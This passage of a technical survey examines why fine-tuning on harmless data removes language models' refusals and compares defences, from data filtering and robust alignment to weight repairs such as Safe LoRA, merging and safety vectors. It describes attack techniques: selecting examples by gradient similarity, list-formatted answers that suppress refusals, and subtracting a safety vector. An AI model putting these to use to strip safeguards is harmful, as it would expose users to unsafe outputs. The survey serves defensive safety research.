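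$$\eta\,\langle g(z),g(z')\rangle$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on each example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely.

Researchers computed the average gradient for ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and again for the same requests with safe answers. They scored each harmless example by its gradient's similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of 100 examples from Alpaca. The 100 highest-scoring examples gave an average attack success rate of 66.5%, about the same as 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). Random examples gave 13.0%, and the lowest-scoring ones 3.8%.

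Many of the high-scoring examples asked for lists or calculations, so He and colleagues took random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. The early tokens plausibly explain the increase, as He and colleagues suggest, because a model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with "I'm sorry". They also found that gradients from the first ten answer tokens were the most informative for choosing examples.

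Maths examples also weakened safety in tests by He and colleagues. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems gave an ASR of 41.0%, compared with 3.3% for the same model and data set in the table above. The training settings probably account for much of the gap, since He and colleagues used batches of 20 and found that smaller batches tended to do more damage. They also used different test prompts and a different judge.

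In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject gradient conflict as the main cause of lost refusals. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen because their gradients should conflict little with safety. The attack success rate rose from 0–6.2% to 52.7–54.6%. It rose to 61.8–70.6% when they chose examples with another group's selection method, and to 63.4–83.0% when they chose them at random.

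Guo et al. call this damage comparable, although the low-conflict examples caused up to 29 points less. Their first selection method is also a problem because, by their description, it ranks examples only by similarity to a harmful gradient. He et al. had already tried this without success. Fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-ranked ones. The ranking worked only when they also used the gradients of safe answers. So Guo et al.'s first test probably did not use the kind of examples that had proved nearly harmless in 2024.

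Fine-tuning can destroy refusals without specially chosen examples. The damage may build up over many ordinary ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from Dolly. The weights moved steadily along a direction associated with unsafe behaviour, and the safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

### How far the hidden states move

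Another explanation is that fine-tuning moves hidden states away from their positions in the aligned model. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025), also from the group behind SWAT, measures one form of this drift. It defines each layer's refusal direction as the average last-token hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to hidden states makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply.

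They recomputed this direction during training and compared it with the original. The direction rotated in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, fastest in the first epoch and strongly in the layers near the output. Then they added a penalty for moving the hidden states of training examples along the original direction. The models kept more of their refusals, although a very strong penalty hurt their performance on the task. SWAT uses a related idea, choosing the modules that least disturb a classifier of harmful and harmless hidden states.

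However, the amount of drift is a poor guide to safety. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty on the distance between its hidden states and those of the aligned model in every layer. For comparison, they trained the same model without the penalty on 500 harmless examples of classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Between steps 120 and 480 of the harmful run, the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%, while the distance stayed at about 35, below that of the harmless run.

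A similar test on the weights gave the same result. The harmful run stayed within a distance of 1 from the aligned weights, while the harmless run moved more than 2 away. Between steps 60 and 600 of the harmful run, harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88.

A model can therefore lose its refusals without its hidden states moving far. But both harmful runs used a penalty that forced this movement to stay small, so they don't show that it is small in ordinary fine-tuning. They also don't rule out the explanation that refusals depend on how far a hidden state lies along the refusal direction. A hidden state can move 35 units at right angles to that direction without changing its position along it, while a move of 5 units back along it might be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

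Less evidence supports the idea that the weights have to move in one particular direction. In eight further runs, Lu and colleagues allowed each LoRA adapter to change its matrix only along a randomly chosen direction. More than 65% of the answers became harmful in every run, even though the eight updates were almost at right angles to each other. The "danger" direction in the weights of Qwen3 8B may describe how the weights usually move in a training run, but many other directions seem to have the same effect.

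Lu and colleagues trained on data that included harmful examples while penalising any change to the last-token hidden states of eight harmful prompts in a single layer. With the penalty in layer 2, 76.8% of test answers were harmful, compared with 55.9% in layer 30 and only 5.8% in the last layer. Their explanation is that later layers can work around a restriction placed earlier. No layer follows the last one, and its hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the first token of the reply. Keeping that state fixed therefore nearly fixes the first token, which connects this result to the early-token explanation.

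### The path from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that alignment trains a model to link harmful requests to refusals, and that fine-tuning disrupts this link near the output. In their account, the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them. They support this with measurements of the weights and hidden states.

The measurements of the weights use the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. Take $N$ harmful prompts $x_i$, each with a refusal $y_i$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ with respect to the weights of one module. The estimate of the Fisher matrix for that module is

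$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^\top$$

Now choose a direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of weights. The quantity $v^\top F v$ is the average of $(g_i\cdot v)^2$, so it is large if moving the weights along $v$ quickly changes the probability of the refusals. The highest value that any direction can give is the top eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which Guo and colleagues call the sharpness of the module. In theory, a small step of length $\varepsilon$ in the sharpest direction changes the model's distribution of answers by a KL divergence of about

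$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2$$

If a module has two weights, and two prompts give gradients of (3, 0) and (1, 0), the top eigenvalue is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Changing the first weight by 0.1 then gives a divergence of 0.025, and changing the second has no effect. If the top eigenvalue were 11.2 times as large, the same change to the first weight would give a divergence of 0.28.

Guo and colleagues found that increase in the last layer's down matrix, the final matrix of its MLP. They first gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. For comparison, they trained another copy on science questions and gave it the same fine-tuning. Sharpness for correct science answers rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer's down matrix. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals fell.

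They conclude that fine-tuning makes the route to refusal fragile near the output. There are two reasons to doubt that the increase in sharpness is a cause of the lost refusals. First, they measured the increase after the refusals had gone. Second, the extra safety training before fine-tuning had lowered sharpness in most layers by roughly a factor of 100. This should have made refusals harder to disturb, but the model still lost them.

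This estimate of sharpness also depends on how probable the refusals are. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that token's score, before conversion to a probability, has a magnitude of 0.01. At 0.9 the magnitude is 0.1, and its square is 100 times larger. The test prompts came from the safety training set, so the model had learned to predict those refusals very well, and fine-tuning then made refusals less likely. These changes in probability alone would explain some of the fall in sharpness and some of the later rise. They do not so easily explain why the rise was confined to the last layers.

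The measurements of hidden states are more direct. Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state from each layer into token scores, as the model normally does only after its last layer. They applied it at the position where the answer begins, then subtracted the highest score of any compliance token from the highest score of any refusal token. In the aligned model, this margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. The fine-tuned model kept some tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply was stronger.

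They next tried to restore the refusals by activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one model into another as it processes the same prompt. Patches from the aligned model had more effect in later layers, and a patch in the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost margin. This figure is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because only a normalisation and the conversion to token scores follow the last layer. A patch there replaces almost everything that determines the margin, so it would work nearly as well if the damage had happened much earlier.

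Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples greatly reduced refusals. ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for the original Llama 3.1 8B, from zero to 85.7% for a version with 256 extra safety examples, and from zero to 59.6% for the one with about 10,000. The version with 256 safety examples also fell from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. LoRA did much less harm. The same version reached an ASR of 24.5% with a slightly higher MMLU score, and the original model's ASR fell to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, however, LoRA gave ASRs of 58.8% and 44.8%.

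Refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's ability to recognise harm survives fine-tuning. The evidence would be stronger if they had also checked whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, because a model trained on a few refusals may refuse too many. They tested the repaired models' knowledge and reading, but those tests might not reveal excessive refusal.

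Even without further training, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The researchers argue that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have that knowledge. But a similar opening worked on the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training. The result shows that the model can continue a refusal, an ability it probably acquired in pretraining.

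### Which explanations fit together

The routing and early-token explanations are largely compatible. Guo and colleagues measured hidden states at the position that produces the first answer token, so they studied inside the model the same event that Qi and colleagues observed in its output. Gradient conflict can help explain which training examples disturb that token most. Drift is also compatible with this account if its direction and the layer where it happens are what matter.

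Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction changes substantially during fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' report of little change in the representation of refusal after training on up to 400 harmful examples. Both findings may be right, because Du's group trained for ten epochs on far more data and recomputed the direction during training. If the representation of refusal can persist in a model that no longer refuses, some of the damage must occur in the later step where the model turns that representation into words.

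It is also unclear how much of a model's safety depends on this one route. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding localised components for refusal does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. The ability to write harmful answers matters too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested models that were pruned, meaning selected weights were removed, and then fine-tuned on Dolly. After fine-tuning, the pruned Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness score of 0.036, compared with 0.300 for the unpruned model. For Qwen2.5 32B the reduction was much smaller, from 0.224 to 0.153.

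## Defences before and after the fine-tuning run

Some defences change the fine-tuning data, prepare the model during alignment for later fine-tuning, or repair the weights after fine-tuning. They don't change the fine-tuning run itself. Each needs something different, such as the customer's data, the developer's alignment data or an unaligned copy of the model, so few people can use all of them.

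### Adding refusals to the data

Adding refusals to the training data is the simplest way to make the fine-tuning loss reward them. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They took the harmful questions from a collection Anthropic had made by hiring people to provoke harmful answers. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write safe answers, mostly refusals, and checked them by hand.

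"Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" reports similar results for LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, each fine-tuned on instruction data mixed with safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, substantially reduced harmful answers without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. When the data included too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

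These were base models with no alignment to lose, so the experiment shows that a small share of refusals in the training data can teach a model to refuse. This is slightly different from protecting refusals it already has. The repairs by Guo and colleagues are closer to protecting existing refusals, and ten to fifty safety examples were enough for them.

Anyone who chooses the training data can use this defence, including the customer of a closed service. But training on general refusals may not prevent the failures that matter in a particular job. The credit-risk assistant described earlier kept most of its general refusals but lost those about fair lending, so more examples of refusing to write burglary guides would probably not have helped.

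### Filtering out risky examples

The opposite approach is to remove the examples that weaken the model's safety. A toxicity filter can't find them if their content is harmless, so researchers look at how the model processes each example. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LARF, a method that needs only the model's hidden states.

LARF first looks for the layer that affects refusals most. It scales all the weight matrices of one layer at a time up by 10% or 20%, then down by the same amount, and counts how many borderline harmless prompts the model refuses each time. It uses the layer with the largest change in refusals relative to the size of the scaling. This was the 13th layer in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and the 18th in Qwen2.5 7B.

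At that layer, LARF averages the hidden states for harmful requests with compliant answers, and again for the same requests with refusals. Each training example $z$, with hidden state $r(z)$ at its last token, then gets the score

$$\text{score}(z)=\cos\big(r(z),\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}\big)-\cos\big(r(z),\bar r_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Scoring Alpaca with Llama 3.1 took half an hour and 18.4 GB of graphics memory.

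The scores identify examples that damage safety. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench rose from 3.5% to 39.0%, compared with 18.5% for 1,000 random examples.

Removing such examples from real training sets helped much less. On code, maths and medical data, filtering with LARF lowered the ASR by 0 to 6 points compared with choosing examples at random, and task accuracy hardly changed. For Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on code, filtering lowered the ASR from 37.5% to 31.5%, but it had been 9.25% before fine-tuning. The random Alpaca examples also did considerable damage, which suggests that filtering helped little because many of the remaining examples still weaken refusals.

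*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* ranks the whole data set instead of looking only for the worst examples. Its method, SQSD, works with changes to the weights. Someone first has to train two extra copies of the model, one on safety preferences and one on about 3,000 harmful examples. The weight changes in these runs give a safety direction and a danger direction for each module. SQSD then computes the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step on example $z$ would make to module $m$, and adds up

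$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m\left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle$$

where the hats mark directions of length 1. An example scores highly if learning it would move the weights towards the harmful copy and away from the safe one. Dividing by the length of each change matters, because without that step short answers got high scores whether or not they did much damage.

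To test the ranking, the researchers took five sets of 1,000 examples at different levels of risk and fine-tuned a separate model on each. If the ranking is good, the ASR should fall steadily from the riskiest set to the safest. The table shows the results on Dolly, in percent.

| Model and ranking | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, SQSD | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
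| Qwen3 8B, LARF | 84.2 | 70.9 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQSD | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, LARF | 1.3 | 3.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

LARF separated the riskiest and safest sets better on Qwen3 but failed on Llama 2. The gradient method of He and colleagues also failed on Llama 2 and Alpaca, with 5.3% for the riskiest set and 6.0% for the safest, although it had worked well on the same model and data in their own test. SQSD gave a steady fall in 10 of 12 settings. Scores computed with Qwen3 8B also ranked the data correctly for the 32B version, so a provider could score a data set on a small model before training a large one.

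The customer or the provider can filter the fine-tuning data, as long as they have both the data and a suitable model's weights. The effect on the model's performance depends on the task. If the examples that most threaten safety in a bank's data are also the ones that teach the model to assess loans, the bank can't drop them without making the model worse at assessing loans.

### Alignment that anticipates fine-tuning

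Developers could instead align the model in such a way that later fine-tuning does less harm. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, observed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the hidden states a model computes for its own safety examples, and that more harmful data shifts them further. Their defence trains the model during alignment to give the safe answer even when something pushes its hidden states in the worst possible direction:

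$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(w,\epsilon;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is a safe answer and $w$ stands for the weights. The vector $\epsilon$ consists of the disturbances $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L$ that Vaccine adds to the hidden states of the $L$ layers, and $\rho$ limits the length of $\epsilon$.

Finding the exact worst disturbance would take too long, so Vaccine uses an approximation. If $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states of layer $l$, the disturbance is

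$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\|g_1\|^2+\dots+\|g_L\|^2}}$$

Suppose a model has two layers with one number each, the gradients are 3 and 4, and $\rho=2$. The disturbances are then 1.2 and 1.6, and the loss rises by about 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. Any other disturbance of the same length would raise it less.

Every training step therefore takes two passes through the model. The first finds the disturbance, and the second computes the loss with the disturbance in place and updates the weights to lower that loss. Storing a disturbance for every layer takes a lot of memory. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduces memory use by disturbing only selected layers.

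Compared with ordinary alignment, Vaccine lowered the share of harmful answers after contaminated fine-tuning by up to 9.8%, but it also lowered performance on the customer's task by up to 1.8%. These experiments provide little evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data, because Huang and colleagues found that such data alone did not effectively undo the safety of the models they had aligned.

An independent test in *SafeTuneBed* was less favourable to Vaccine. With 5% harmful data, the attack success rate (ASR) rose more slowly under Vaccine than under plain LoRA, but at 30% the two were close. On Alpaca with 30% harmful data, both had an ASR of 38.5%, and the average harmfulness score was 3.28 with Vaccine and 3.53 with plain LoRA.

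The limit $\rho$ may explain this. Lu and colleagues showed that a small movement of the hidden states can be enough to remove refusals. Vaccine prepares the model for small movements in the worst direction, but the customer's training can move the hidden states further than the limit the developer chose.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the attack on the weights instead. Let $f(w)$ be the ordinary alignment loss and $h(w)$ the loss on harmful requests with compliant answers. Booster minimises

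$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

The term in square brackets measures how much one harmful training step of length $\alpha$ would lower the harmful loss, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to this term. Suppose two sets of weights are equally well aligned and both have a harmful loss of 3.0. If a harmful step lowers the loss to 2.2 for the first set but only to 2.9 for the second, Booster's objective favours the second, because an attacker would progress more slowly from there.

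For a small step, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, so Booster steers training toward weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. It simulates only one step, but a real run may take hundreds and could leave the flat region.

A developer has to align the model only once to protect it for every later customer, and does not need to see any customer's data. Booster also needs a set of harmful examples, which a developer probably has.

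To apply Vaccine or Booster as intended, a customer who receives a finished model would have to start from the unaligned version and align it themselves. This is possible in principle for Llama 2, because Meta published the base model, but the customer would be replacing Meta's alignment with their own. A provider that hosts another company's open model has the same problem.

### Projecting the finished update

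Customers with access to the weights can still repair them after training. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that removes parts of the finished LoRA update. The method needs no data or further training, only the weights of the aligned model and its unaligned counterpart.

For each matrix, the difference $V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{unaligned}}$ shows what alignment changed. The method treats the space that $V$ spans as the safe one. The matrix that projects onto this space is

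$$C=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

and Safe LoRA replaces the update $\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ with $C\,\Delta W$ if the two are too dissimilar:

$$\Delta W'=\begin{cases}C\,\Delta W & \text{if }\cos(\Delta W,\,C\,\Delta W)<\tau\\[2pt] \Delta W & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ determines how many layers the method changes.

Take a matrix with only two weights, and suppose alignment moved them in the direction (0.8, 0.6). Then

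$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

The projection of an update (2, −1) onto the safety direction is (0.8, 0.6). The update has length 2.24 and its projection has length 1, so the cosine between them is 1/2.24 = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, this cosine is too low, so Safe LoRA replaces the update with (0.8, 0.6) and discards the remainder, (1.2, −1.6), which is perpendicular to the safety direction. An update of (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.98 with its projection, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged.

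This example also shows a weakness of the rule. An update of (−0.8, −0.6) would exactly undo the alignment, yet it lies entirely in the safe space. Its projection is therefore identical to it, the cosine is 1, and Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged. The method removes changes unrelated to alignment, but it cannot distinguish changes that strengthen alignment from those that reverse it.

$C$ also has no effect if $V$ is square and invertible, which is likely after full training of an attention matrix, because $V$ then spans the whole space and $C$ is the identity. In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a formula that is faster to compute, $\hat C=VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. This shrinks an update most in the directions that alignment changed least. The method therefore probably works because of this approximation, although they present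 it as a way to save time.

Hsu and colleagues report that, with Safe LoRA, a model fine-tuned on purely harmful data stayed about as safe as the original. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on harmless data, in the same experiments where they measured ordinary LoRA. The table compares the most accurate version of each model with ordinary LoRA and with Safe LoRA, on the two tasks where models write out their reasoning. Each cell gives the LoRA percentage, then the Safe LoRA percentage.

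| Model | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers after maths | Science accuracy | Harmful answers after science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.8 → 32.7 | 11.2 → 7.2 | 55.4 → 47.4 | 10.8 → 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 → 67.8 | 6.9 → 3.2 | 74.1 → 69.9 | 3.6 → 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.8 → 79.1 | 8.5 → 6.9 | 75.3 → 76.8 | 14.2 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8 → 81.6 | 7.0 → 5.9 | 77.7 → 75.9 | 5.7 → 9.7 |

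After fine-tuning on maths, Safe LoRA made every model safer and the two Qwen models more accurate. After fine-tuning on science, it made both 8B models less accurate and less safe. Ordinary LoRA had left these two models slightly safer than before fine-tuning, so there was no loss of safety to repair, and Safe LoRA raised their rates of harmful answers above the original 5.1% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen.

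A developer could pick the safest Safe LoRA version instead of the most accurate one. For Llama 3.1 8B on maths, this cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%, only slightly above the 45.9% it had before fine-tuning. For Qwen3 8B on science, even the safest version gave harmful answers more often than ordinary LoRA, and its accuracy was ten points lower.

### Going part of the way back

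Merging needs even less than Safe LoRA does. It takes a weighted average of the model before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ this halves every change that fine-tuning made. The update (2, −1) from the example above becomes (1, −0.5).

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this merging on Llama 3 8B, with three training runs per task. After fine-tuning on conversations between patients and doctors, the model gave harmful answers to 38.9% of HEx-PHI prompts, up from 1.2%. Merging cut this to 4.1% and left the task score at 0.57. It also cut the rate from 11.7% to 4.3% after fine-tuning on code, and from 14.8% to 6.4% after fine-tuning on reasoning. Values of $\lambda$ around 0.5 to 0.6 worked best.

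The model can still do the task without half of its fine-tuning update, so part of the update was apparently unnecessary. The medical score is not very demanding, since it measures an answer's similarity to a reference answer and was already 0.52 before fine-tuning, but scores on the coding and reasoning tests did not fall either.

Refusals seem to recover faster than the weights move back. A finding in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* may explain why. In the Qwen3 8B run described earlier, most of the fall in safety came after the weights had already made most of their movement in the danger direction, so undoing only the last part of that movement could restore most of the lost safety.

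This can't be the full explanation, because the merged version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.9% of HEx-PHI prompts, compared with 9.8% for the fine-tuned model and 5.9% for the original. Farn and colleagues tested only models of up to eight billion parameters and used only harmless data, so merging may work less well against a deliberate attack.

Another option is to keep the whole update and add more safety on top. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, do this with RESTA. It uses the same kind of difference as Safe LoRA, the aligned weights minus the unaligned ones, which researchers call a safety vector when they treat it as something to add:

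$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unaligned}})$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the update (2, −1) in the two-weight example becomes (2.4, −0.7). This moves the weights further in the alignment direction and leaves the perpendicular part of the update unchanged.

Before adding the safety vector, RESTA can also apply DARE (drop and rescale) to the fine-tuning update. DARE sets a random share $p$ of the weight changes to zero and divides the others by $1-p$. With $p=0.9$, a change of 0.02 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise. The average is still 0.02, so DARE does not by itself move the model back towards its original weights. The idea is that many changes are redundant, and removing them leaves less to interfere with the safety vector.

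Bhardwaj and colleagues reduced how often fine-tuned Llama 2 models gave unsafe answers on a test of harmful questions. The average rate over several subjects fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for models fine-tuned with LoRA-style training, and from 22.2% to 4.3% for models that were fully fine-tuned.

Other evidence for DARE is weaker. When Farn and colleagues used it to merge the medical model, 23.4% of the answers to HEx-PHI prompts were still harmful, compared with 4.1% for the plain average. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each method by task performance, so the DARE version may have done worse only because it kept more of the update.

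Anyone who holds the weights can merge models or add a safety vector in seconds. Merging needs only the model the customer started from, while RESTA also needs an unaligned counterpart. An attacker with the same models could subtract the safety vector to undo the defence.

### Comparing repairs on the same damaged models

The original papers on these defences are hard to compare. *SafeTuneBed* counted 24 methods from about one year, and over 60% of them used a combination of data sets that no other method used. Seth and colleagues therefore applied a range of methods to the models they had damaged with harmless data.

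The table gives the average refusal rate on harmful prompts, in percent, for three methods. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector, as RESTA does when used without DARE. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the original model with modified gradients. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the damaged model to make a given set of harmful answers less likely.

| Model and training data | Original | Damaged | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
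|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Task arithmetic was the best of the three methods when fine-tuning had done little harm. In the worst case, it recovered 54 points but left the model below its original refusal rate. The two methods that involve training did better in that case, but they take hours, and SafeGrad requires the original training data.

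In the maths case, task arithmetic raised the model's refusal rate to 16 points above its original level. Seth and colleagues made their safety vector by further training a model on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers, so adding it can introduce refusals that the original model never had.

Some of the new refusals may be needless. The average covers only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and Seth and colleagues therefore warn against treating a higher score as proof of safety. Their evaluation measures refusals of harmless but alarming prompts separately, and the figures in the table don't include them. NPO's 99.1% could come from a well-repaired model or from one that refuses far too much.

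Seven methods that act during fine-tuning, among them Lisa and a tamper-resistance method called TAR, barely beat undefended fine-tuning, with refusal rates no higher than 22% across model families. Each result comes from one run with fixed training settings, so better settings might have helped some of these methods. But a customer choosing a defence from its published results would not have expected it to do this badly.

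The comparison also does not test Vaccine during alignment, the stage Huang and colleagues designed it for. Seth and colleagues instead group it with SafeGrad and run it in place of the ordinary trainer on the customer's data. It did well there, so customers may be able to use it after all, though for a different purpose.

SCRUB, one of the repairs for finished models, cut accuracy on GSM8K to zero. It has no mechanism for protecting the model's abilities.

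Adding a safety vector at the wrong strength can reduce both refusals and accuracy. In the medical case, Seth and colleagues first added the vector to Llama 3.2 3B at full strength. Refusals fell to 13.5%, and accuracy on medical exam questions fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. At a fifth of that strength, the same vector raised HarmBench refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% and left accuracy at 50.0%.

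RESTA scored only 60.0% on HarmBench in this case. It also lowered refusals on AdvBench from 81.5% to 76.5% and accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%. RESTA resembles task arithmetic except for DARE's random thinning, so the thinning may have done more harm than good, although the two methods also used different strengths.

SafeMERGE gave the best result. It averages the weights only in layers where the update is poorly aligned with the safety vector. It raised refusals to 72.0% on HarmBench and 92.0% on AdvBench, with an accuracy of 53.1%, and took about four seconds.

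SafeMERGE does less well when the test includes harmless prompts. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B and gave them 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Needless refusals rose by 15 percentage points on average, an increase few companies would accept.

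Their own repair, SPECTRA, raised needless refusals by 0.2 points on average. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original model and strengthens it in the weights of the fine-tuned one:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,r\,r^\top\Pi W$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the module's output that is most active when the model processes harmful prompts. The module's output $h$ becomes $h+\alpha(r^\top\Pi h)\,r$. With $\alpha=0.015$, this pushes the output towards refusal by 0.15 for a harmful prompt where $r^\top\Pi h=10$, and by 0.015 for a harmless prompt where $r^\top\Pi h=1$.

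SPECTRA worked best on the most damaged model, a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on finance. Its ASR fell from 21% to 0% on plain harmful requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful requests about finance. The other four models had an ASR of 0% or 1% on plain requests before the repair, so SPECTRA mainly protected them against jailbreaks and harmful requests in their own fields. The finance version of Llama 2 improved little by most measures. One type of jailbreak still succeeded 47% of the time, down from 62%, and two others succeeded as often as before or not at all. Chhabra and colleagues also had to tune the strength and the size of $\Pi$ for each model, so a customer would need harmful and harmless test prompts to do the same.

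## Constraining the updates during fine-tuning

Whoever runs the fine-tuning, whether a provider or a customer with open weights, can limit damage to the model's safety during training by restricting how the weights change while leaving them trainable. Repairs to a finished model, by contrast, have to undo damage that ordinary training has already done.

### Alternating between safety data and task data

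Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, began with a simple schedule that alternates between some steps of training on safety examples and some on the customer's data. They aligned Llama 2 7B themselves and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, mostly sentiment classification but a tenth of them harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety classifier flagged 51.6% of the model's answers to harmful prompts. Alternating 500 steps on each kind of data lowered this to 46.0%, but half of the training then went into safety. With only 100 safety steps for every 900 task steps, the share was 49.0%, hardly better than with no defence.

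Their explanation is that the weights drift too far during the long task phase for a short safety phase to bring them back. Lisa therefore penalises distance from the point where the previous phase ended:

$$\text{safety phase: }\ \min_w\ f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_{\text{task}}\|^2\qquad\quad \text{task phase: }\ \min_w\ h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_{\text{safe}}\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the loss on the safety data, $h$ is the loss on the customer's data, $w_{\text{task}}$ and $w_{\text{safe}}$ are the weights at the end of the latest task phase and the latest safety phase, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

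Suppose a model has one weight, with $f=\frac12w^2$ and $h=\frac12(w-1)^2$, so the best value is 0 for safety and 1 for the task. Without the penalty, each phase that runs to completion erases the other's work, and the weight swings between 0 and 1. With $\rho=1$ it eventually swings between 1/3 and 2/3, and with $\rho=9$ between about 0.47 and 0.53. The penalty prevents either phase from undoing the other's work and leads to a compromise between the two losses.

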